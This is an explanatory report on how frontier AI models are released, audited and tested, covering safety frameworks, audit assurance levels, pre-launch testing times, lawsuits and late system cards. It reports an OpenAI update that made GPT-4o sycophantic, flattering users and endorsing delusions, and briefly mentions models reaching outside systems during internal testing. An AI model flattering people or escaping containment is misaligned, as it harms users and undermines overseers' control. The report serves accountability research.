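# AI companies' model releases: the evidence on accountability and outside checks

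## How a frontier model is released and who can check it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build them. A few recent laws set some requirements, but otherwise each company decides when a model is ready to release. Critics say that the companies release models faster than anyone can check them, and that nobody outside can hold them accountable. The companies reply that they test heavily, invite outside evaluators and hold models back when tests go badly. The release process starts with training and continues well after launch, and outsiders see little of it.

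### From training to launch

AI companies set most of the rules for their own releases. In a safety framework, a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The main part of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

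OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" when it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it could create a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen. For these models, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

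The first stage is training. The company alone decides when to start, what data to use and how much computing power to use, and outsiders may not know that a run is under way. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a developer could disclose at this stage: the expected start and end dates, the computing power, a description of the data, the location of the computing cluster, and whether the company expects the model to approach a risk threshold.

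Staff may use a model in their own work before its public release, and some models used this way are never released. This internal deployment is probably the hardest part of the process to see from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product, and that even an auditor might not know about them by default. In August 2026, after an incident in which its models reached outside systems during internal testing, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at all stages of training.

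Company staff then test the model for dangerous capabilities and compare the results with the thresholds. Testers can underestimate a dangerous model if they don't try hard enough to draw out what it can do. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment on this effort, and nine include one on when or how often to test. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, usually with access that the developer grants. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, a select few had early access, and the contracts were confidential. The developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that drew on non-public information.

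If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, or tighter protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any filters). All twelve frameworks make some promise about safeguards at deployment. A critic of OpenAI's framework complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's wording seems to support this complaint, since OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

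Management decides whether to launch a model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership makes the final decision, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a launch and eight set conditions for halting development, but outsiders learn that a condition was met only if the company discloses it. Companies can also change these arrangements. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to align its practices with new laws in California and Europe, and by August it was preparing another version of its main one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach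 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The developer publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, with the model or some time after it. The card reports the developer's tests and safeguards, and it is most outsiders' only source of information about everything described so far. Brundage and colleagues found that many cards leave out details of method and some do not name the outside evaluators whose work they mention. A newer kind of document, the risk report, sets out the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose, including in internal use.

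After launch, anyone can test the public product, but only the company can see how it is used overall. The company can also change the product without retraining a model, by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or routing some users to a different model, and any of these changes may alter what the system will do. Companies often make such changes without giving outside evaluators access to reassess the system, so a system card can be out of date within weeks.

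### Inside, outside and government checks

Internal accountability means advisory groups, boards and named people responsible for safety. These people can see the most, but they work for a company that wants to release its model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Third-party scrutiny comes from evaluators, academics and auditors who do not work for the developer. They have less reason to please it, though many depend on its goodwill for access and some depend on it for money.

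Governments, too, have mostly relied on companies to invite them to test models. At the Bletchley summit in the UK in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have since tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But companies can still refuse government testing unless a statute requires it.

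Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the checking, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do with auditors of company accounts.

### What an audit is, and the four assurance levels

"Testing", "red teaming" and "auditing" are different activities, though writers on AI safety often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a company claims that its new model is too weak at biology to need stronger safeguards. An evaluator measures how well the model does on biology tasks. A red team attacks the model, looking for prompts or tricks that get dangerous help out of it. Red teaming is one form of evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A verifier checks whether the company's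 specific claim is true, perhaps by rerunning the company's own test. An auditor verifies the company's claims and also evaluates its practices against a standard, which requires non-public information such as decision records, logs and interviews with staff.

The definition comes from Brundage and colleagues, who argue that auditors should assess the whole company. An auditor could assess the flagship model correctly and still misjudge the company if it has a riskier internal model, or if its public interface is secure but the servers that store the weights are not. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much to trust an audit.

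| Level | Length | What the auditor works with | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; practice that departs from the documents | Already |
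| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments; reruns of some company tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
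| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest step is from AAL-1, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, to AAL-2, where the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered directly. Both levels are of little use against a company that sets out to deceive, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

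Sources differ on how far current practice falls short. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that companies already use. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the highest level that current practice reaches, which fits better with their finding that most evaluators get no special access. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but admit that work at this level would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, could in principle get closer to AAL-2.

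Some of the people behind the proposal have a stake in it. Brundage, the former policy chief in Fortune's headline, has a new institute that campaigns for audits, and several of his more than forty co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models. Still, they are frank about how little the cheapest kind of audit can detect, which someone merely selling audits would have reason to play down.

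### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Early launches had hardly any law to answer to, so critics judged them against two sets of voluntary promises.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two directly concern releases. The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new release within scope, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The other six cover information sharing, security for unreleased weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels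 for AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

How much the July promises require depends on how "within scope" and "significant" are read. The promises apply to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship is in scope. If it means the time of each release, a company that trails its rivals could launch its best model and owe no report. A second round in September, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead used the signatory's own most advanced model as the benchmark. The July text also gives no deadline for the report, so a company that publishes weeks after launch can argue that it kept its word. OpenAI's later promise to publish its findings "with each frontier model release" leaves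 less room for delay. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The second set of commitments came out of the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including all the leading American ones, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. According to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold,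 the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This goes further than the White House text, which has no stopping rule. The pledge is weaker on outside checks than it looks. Its accountability section commits a company to internal governance, with roles and resources. Its transparency section exempts sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Signatories must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

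Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published frameworks. The six missing from it are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### The accountability gap

An accountability gap is a promise or duty that nobody outside the company can both check and enforce. If a company launches a model without a system card, anyone can see that the card is missing, but nobody can compel the company to produce it under a voluntary pledge. A regulator may have the power to fine a company over internal deployment, but it can't use that power if it never learns which models the staff are using.

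Five questions help to find out whether a particular case belongs here, and they work for a launch as well as for a break-in, a contract or a dismissal:

1. What had the company promised, or what did the law require?
2. What did the company do, and when?
3. Who outside could see it?
4. What followed?
5. How does the company answer?

On the second question, a short testing period before launch does not by itself show that testing was inadequate. The companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments did not promise a minimum testing time. Companies typically test during training as well as before launch, so the final week may include only the last reruns, and a model that differs little from a tested predecessor needs less new testing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for scalable testing to keep up with faster updates. Speed is evidence of inadequate testing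 when it leaves too little time for a particular test. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks, so an evaluator who gets the model for a few days cannot complete one, even if the company's own staff tested it for months.

A launch that does no visible harm is also weak evidence that the checks worked. The model may have been too limited to hurt anyone, so its safeguards were never tested, or the harm may be slow or hard to trace. A short run of harmless launches can also be luck. If careless checking let through one harmful model in every twenty, a company would still have about a 60% chance of ten harmless launches in a row. The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for more than a year before the first of its two crashes exposed how far the regulator had let Boeing certify its own work. A fault found before release, with a record of what the company did about it, is better evidence that a check worked.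 Outsiders can weigh that evidence only if the company, or someone with access, publishes the record.

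## Testing time before launch: GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had already promised the White House that it would put major new models through internal and external red teaming. Its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also called for tests of catastrophic risks. Neither commitment set a minimum testing time. The framework was still new, and GPT-4o, which was to power ChatGPT, was the company's first big chance to apply it.

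### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post's account of the GPT-4o launch, reprinted by the Sun Journal, relies mainly on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product. One of the three said that the company had "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "We basically failed at the process."

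Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* supports her claim about the held-back features, reporting that the voice functions were delayed until the autumn because safety tests were unfinished.

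A representative of the preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risks, also spoke to the Post anonymously. He agreed that the evaluations took place in one week and said this was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

He also described preparations that make the week look less careless. In April he realised that time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team started rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

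The one-week figure is very well supported for anonymous reporting, because the critics and the company's representative agree on it. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and outsiders can't settle that without knowing which tests the team ran and which it would have run with more time. The party invitation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan launches in advance and even the unhappy employees expected the model to pass.

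Under OpenAI's fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version the company released, but the launch would have gone ahead anyway. The preparedness team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Finishing every test on schedule can still achieve little if the people interpreting the results are rushed.

Nobody outside OpenAI could see any of this in May. The Post's findings came out two months after the launch, and other outlets relayed them, including the Washington Examiner in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. Held said that OpenAI had committed to allow more time in future. This promise, too, was voluntary and did not specify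 how much time.

### From months to days

Less than a year after the promise, the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes the same change, from months of testing to days.

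City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. A current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. The company said it still prioritised safety, and pointed to automated tools and testing on "near final" models.

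Automation can reasonably shorten some tests. A team with a fixed set of biology questions and a program that grades the replies can buy more computing power and finish in hours without losing anything. It can't do that with a trial that measures how much a model helps real novices, a red team that needs time to learn a new model's weaknesses, or a test that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's revised framework from the same month allowed for scalable testing, so the shorter schedule looks like deliberate policy.

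Testing near-final versions also saves time, because the work can start before the model is finished. But the public may get a different model from the one the testers saw. In February 2025, for example, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved before the final one) a week before the release.

The six months before GPT-4's release are an imperfect baseline, because they may include repairs as well as tests, and the company's staff had less experience testing such models in 2023 than in 2025. A better comparison would count the tests, the people and the hours of expert work. The Financial Times' sources did say that resources had fallen along with time, which is harder to explain by better tools alone, but none of the eight was named or gave a figure.

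Evidence from a named source came within days. In mid-April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. METR had tested them before the launch, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying the work was "conducted in a relatively short time". METR had also used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

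That caveat matters because a low score from a hurried test can leave a capable model without extra safeguards, and users then have months to find what the tester missed. METR's statement is better evidence than the anonymous quotations because METR made it under its own name despite relying on OpenAI for early access. But it covers only METR's own evaluation, and OpenAI's internal tests may have been longer.

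METR wrote that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", and it did not argue that more time would solve the problem. Evaluators sometimes work quickly even without a developer's deadline. When METR evaluated a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, it spent roughly one workday drawing out the abilities of each. An evaluator with a small staff has to ration its time, so a longer window before launch would help only if someone had the time to use it.

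### How long outside testers got later in 2025

By the end of 2025, some outside evaluators had weeks to test models before launch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight companies' practices, partly by surveying them. The longest continuous pre-launch access it recorded for any outside evaluator was more than two weeks and up to three for GPT-5, more than three and up to five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for xAI, whose model in the comparison was Grok 4.

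| Model | Whose testing | Time before launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months | Financial Times, relayed by City AM |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | One week | Washington Post, reprinted by Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR, on an earlier checkpoint | One week | METR |
| o3 (2025) | METR | "A relatively short time" | METR, quoted by TechCrunch |
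| GPT-5 (2025) | Outside evaluator with the longest access | Over two weeks, at most three | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Outside evaluator with the longest access | Over three weeks, at most five | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Outside evaluator with the longest access | Over five weeks | Future of Life Institute |

The rows measure different things. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover a company's own testing, while the last three show the best access any outside evaluator had, so others testing the same model may have had much less. Some outside access was still short in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute got access to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before the launch.

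Still, it would be unfair to say that GPT-5 was tested for only "days". OpenAI used nine organizations, including METR and the British and American government institutes, and some evaluators got a version without safety filters or without refusal training. Three weeks is about the minimum for an AAL-1 audit, though such an audit also requires internal documents and interviews.

More testing time does not always make for a better check. xAI reported the longest access of the three, but it didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time. Tests that finish before launch may also finish after a company has started using the model. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after its staff were widely using the model, whereas xAI said that its outside tests finished before broad internal use. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no outside evaluators for the models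 in the comparison.

All these models came out in 2025 or earlier. A company can change its access terms with every launch, so neither the figures nor the complaints about GPT-4o and o3 show how long an evaluator gets with a model released in late 2026.

### The update that flattered its users

About a week after o3's launch, OpenAI made a mistake that longer testing would probably not have prevented. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

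OpenAI explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one stage of training, the company scores the model's answers on several signals and adjusts the model to favor answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

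OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were working on emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the launch tests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Several expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

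An extra month of A/B testing might only have produced more approval from users. Their ratings had helped cause the model's sycophancy, and OpenAI then treated their approval as evidence that the update was fine. The process lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule that testers' doubts could stop a launch. OpenAI promised to add the test and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to publish known limitations with its smaller updates. It had not announced this update in advance, and it described its safety testing in system cards only for major new launches.

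Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked it. It is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an admission that it had overruled its own testers. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promises, because the public can read the notes that come with an update but can't see which launches the company blocked.

OpenAI also concluded that tests will never catch everything and that real use reveals the rest, which is its general defence of releasing models quickly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said much the same at the TED conference that month, arguing for deployment "while the stakes are relatively low". The method worked in this case, because a few days of public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. It works much less well for slow harms, such as a person becoming dependent on a chatbot over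 several months, which neither a week of tests nor a weekend of monitoring will show.

### What the lawsuits allege about testing

Families of ChatGPT users have sued over this slower kind of harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son in self-harm and that the company had put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI, then wrote to the company that it and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, replied that safety was the company's highest priority and that parental controls were coming.

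The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI learned of an upcoming Google release, moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before it, and did a one-week evaluation "instead of the months of testing required". It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

Much of this repeats the Washington Post's story. Florida takes the after-party quotation from a news site's July 2024 article, so the court filing adds no new source for it. The claim that Altman overruled his staff would be serious if true, but Florida cites no document or testimony for it in its passage on GPT-4o's tests. It also doesn't identify any rule that required months of testing.

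Florida links the harm GPT-4o did to several users, including Raine, with an admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update. But Florida also places Raine's death on the day of Altman's TED appearance, more than a week before that update came out, so the update can't have contributed to his death. The version he used may have been sycophantic too, as OpenAI's earlier internal discussions suggest, but Florida would have to prove that separately.

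The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, not for the kind of harm in these cases. More weeks of testing for those risks would probably have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o responds to a lonely or delusional person. A year after GPT-4o came out, OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy. That admission seems more useful to the plaintiffs than the one-week schedule.

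Florida's case relies on a state law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, not on a minimum testing time. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". If courts accept this approach, a company that advertises its careful testing could have to defend that claim in court, even though no law set how long it had to test. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable.

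Other states followed in June 2026 with a subpoena to OpenAI about the safety of its users. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 42 states took part and describes sycophancy as a central concern. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its customers (Fortune, 2026).

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same counsel and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The eight suits therefore don't amount to separate investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful,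 especially to children. They also allege that OpenAI released one product after another with too little testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs.

Arizona alleges that OpenAI "put profits over safety" in its rush to introduce ChatGPT, according to KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026). Iowa accuses the company of "recklessly introducing unsafe ChatGPT models to the public", as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Iowa also brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

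The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. Arkansas also wants the court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The reason for restricting testing is presumably that a test of a capable agent can itself do damage.

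In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections, such as parental controls and break reminders. His reply does not address how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

The states had not proved any of their allegations in court when they filed, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) pointed out. Seven weeks later, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the claims as allegations.

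Some of the private cases are further along. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge decided only that the case could run alongside a related one in a California state court, and did not consider whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly. The California courts have combined that related case with about a dozen others. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four more suits with other lawyers in October and expects them to be added to the combined cases, Bernard and Hendrix report.

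If any of these cases reaches the stage where the two sides must exchange evidence, a court could order OpenAI to hand over its test schedules and internal messages from spring 2024. Staff could also have to testify under oath about who asked for more time and what Altman told them.

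## Models released before their safety reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Without a court order, outsiders mostly have to rely on the system card. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each let the public use a new model before publishing a system card for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that no law required a card at the time. Most of the dates for Gemini and Grok come from TIME.

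| Model | Public availability | First safety document | Fuller document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April (22 days later) | Results on dangerous capabilities, 28 April (34 days); card for the general release, 27 June (94 days) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Scores on a public web page, 14 May (30 days later) | None; OpenAI said it would not publish a system card |
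| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August, according to TIME | A model card, some time after launch |

### Google's "experimental" model

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". Google wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and publish the report at the production launch, she said. But TIME reported that Google had opened the model days earlier to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

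Critics said Google had broken its White House and Seoul promises. They also cited a voluntary code of conduct that Google agreed to after the G7 meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023, under which developers publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Google called the accusation "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google may be right on a literal reading, because none of the passages critics quoted sets a deadline. But when a company promises to publish safety information, people reasonably expect to get it in time to use it. Google could have promised a report "within two months" if that was what it meant. A same-day deadline might push staff to rush their tests, which is a decent argument for some delay, but Google relied on the "experimental" label instead.

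The delay would be more serious if the tests were late too, since the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" when it released the model. More innocently, he suggested, Google might have finished the tests but now waited to publish results until a model was available to all its users.

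Google's own documents give some support to Bankston's suspicion. In its 2 April statement, the company listed two kinds of test it had run before release, but not the dangerous-capability tests in its safety framework. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) included those tests among activities "held prior to release" but gave no results. The 9 May version gave results but no longer used the words "prior to release". It also said that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may have changed the wording for some other reason, so this is not proof.

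Google's framework allows it to rely on an older model in this way. For each danger, Google sets a capability threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level", and an alert threshold well below it. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached no critical level when Google tested it. But the model did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, and in response Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for more than a month before they could read about these results or Google's plan.

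### The protest by UK parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The letter now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

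The signatories rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model if anyone on the internet can use it. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The signatories asked Google to adopt their definition of deployment, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

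Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The statement does not give the date of the institute's test, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

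This was worse for Google than the signatories' complaint that it would not say whether the government had tested the model. The government had received the model too late to test it before the public could use it. The Future of Life Institute's figure of three to five weeks of outside access before launch must refer either to another evaluator's access or to the weeks before the general release in June.

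The letter is unfair to Google in one respect, because it criticises a "minimal" model card without mentioning the results on dangerous capabilities that Google had published four months earlier. Google was also not the only offender. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had chosen it because DeepMind is based in London. The signatories could not force Google to act. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI.

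### OpenAI and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers for use in their own products (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a system card because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had earlier called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

OpenAI's reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report was that its reasoning models, such as o3, were better on many benchmarks. The benchmark table that Google published in May supports this. On a set of hard science questions, o3 scores 83% and GPT-4.1 scores 66%. On a test of fixing real software, they score 69% and 55%. If the stronger model is below a danger threshold, the weaker one probably is too. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could read the card on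 the day GPT-4.1 launched.

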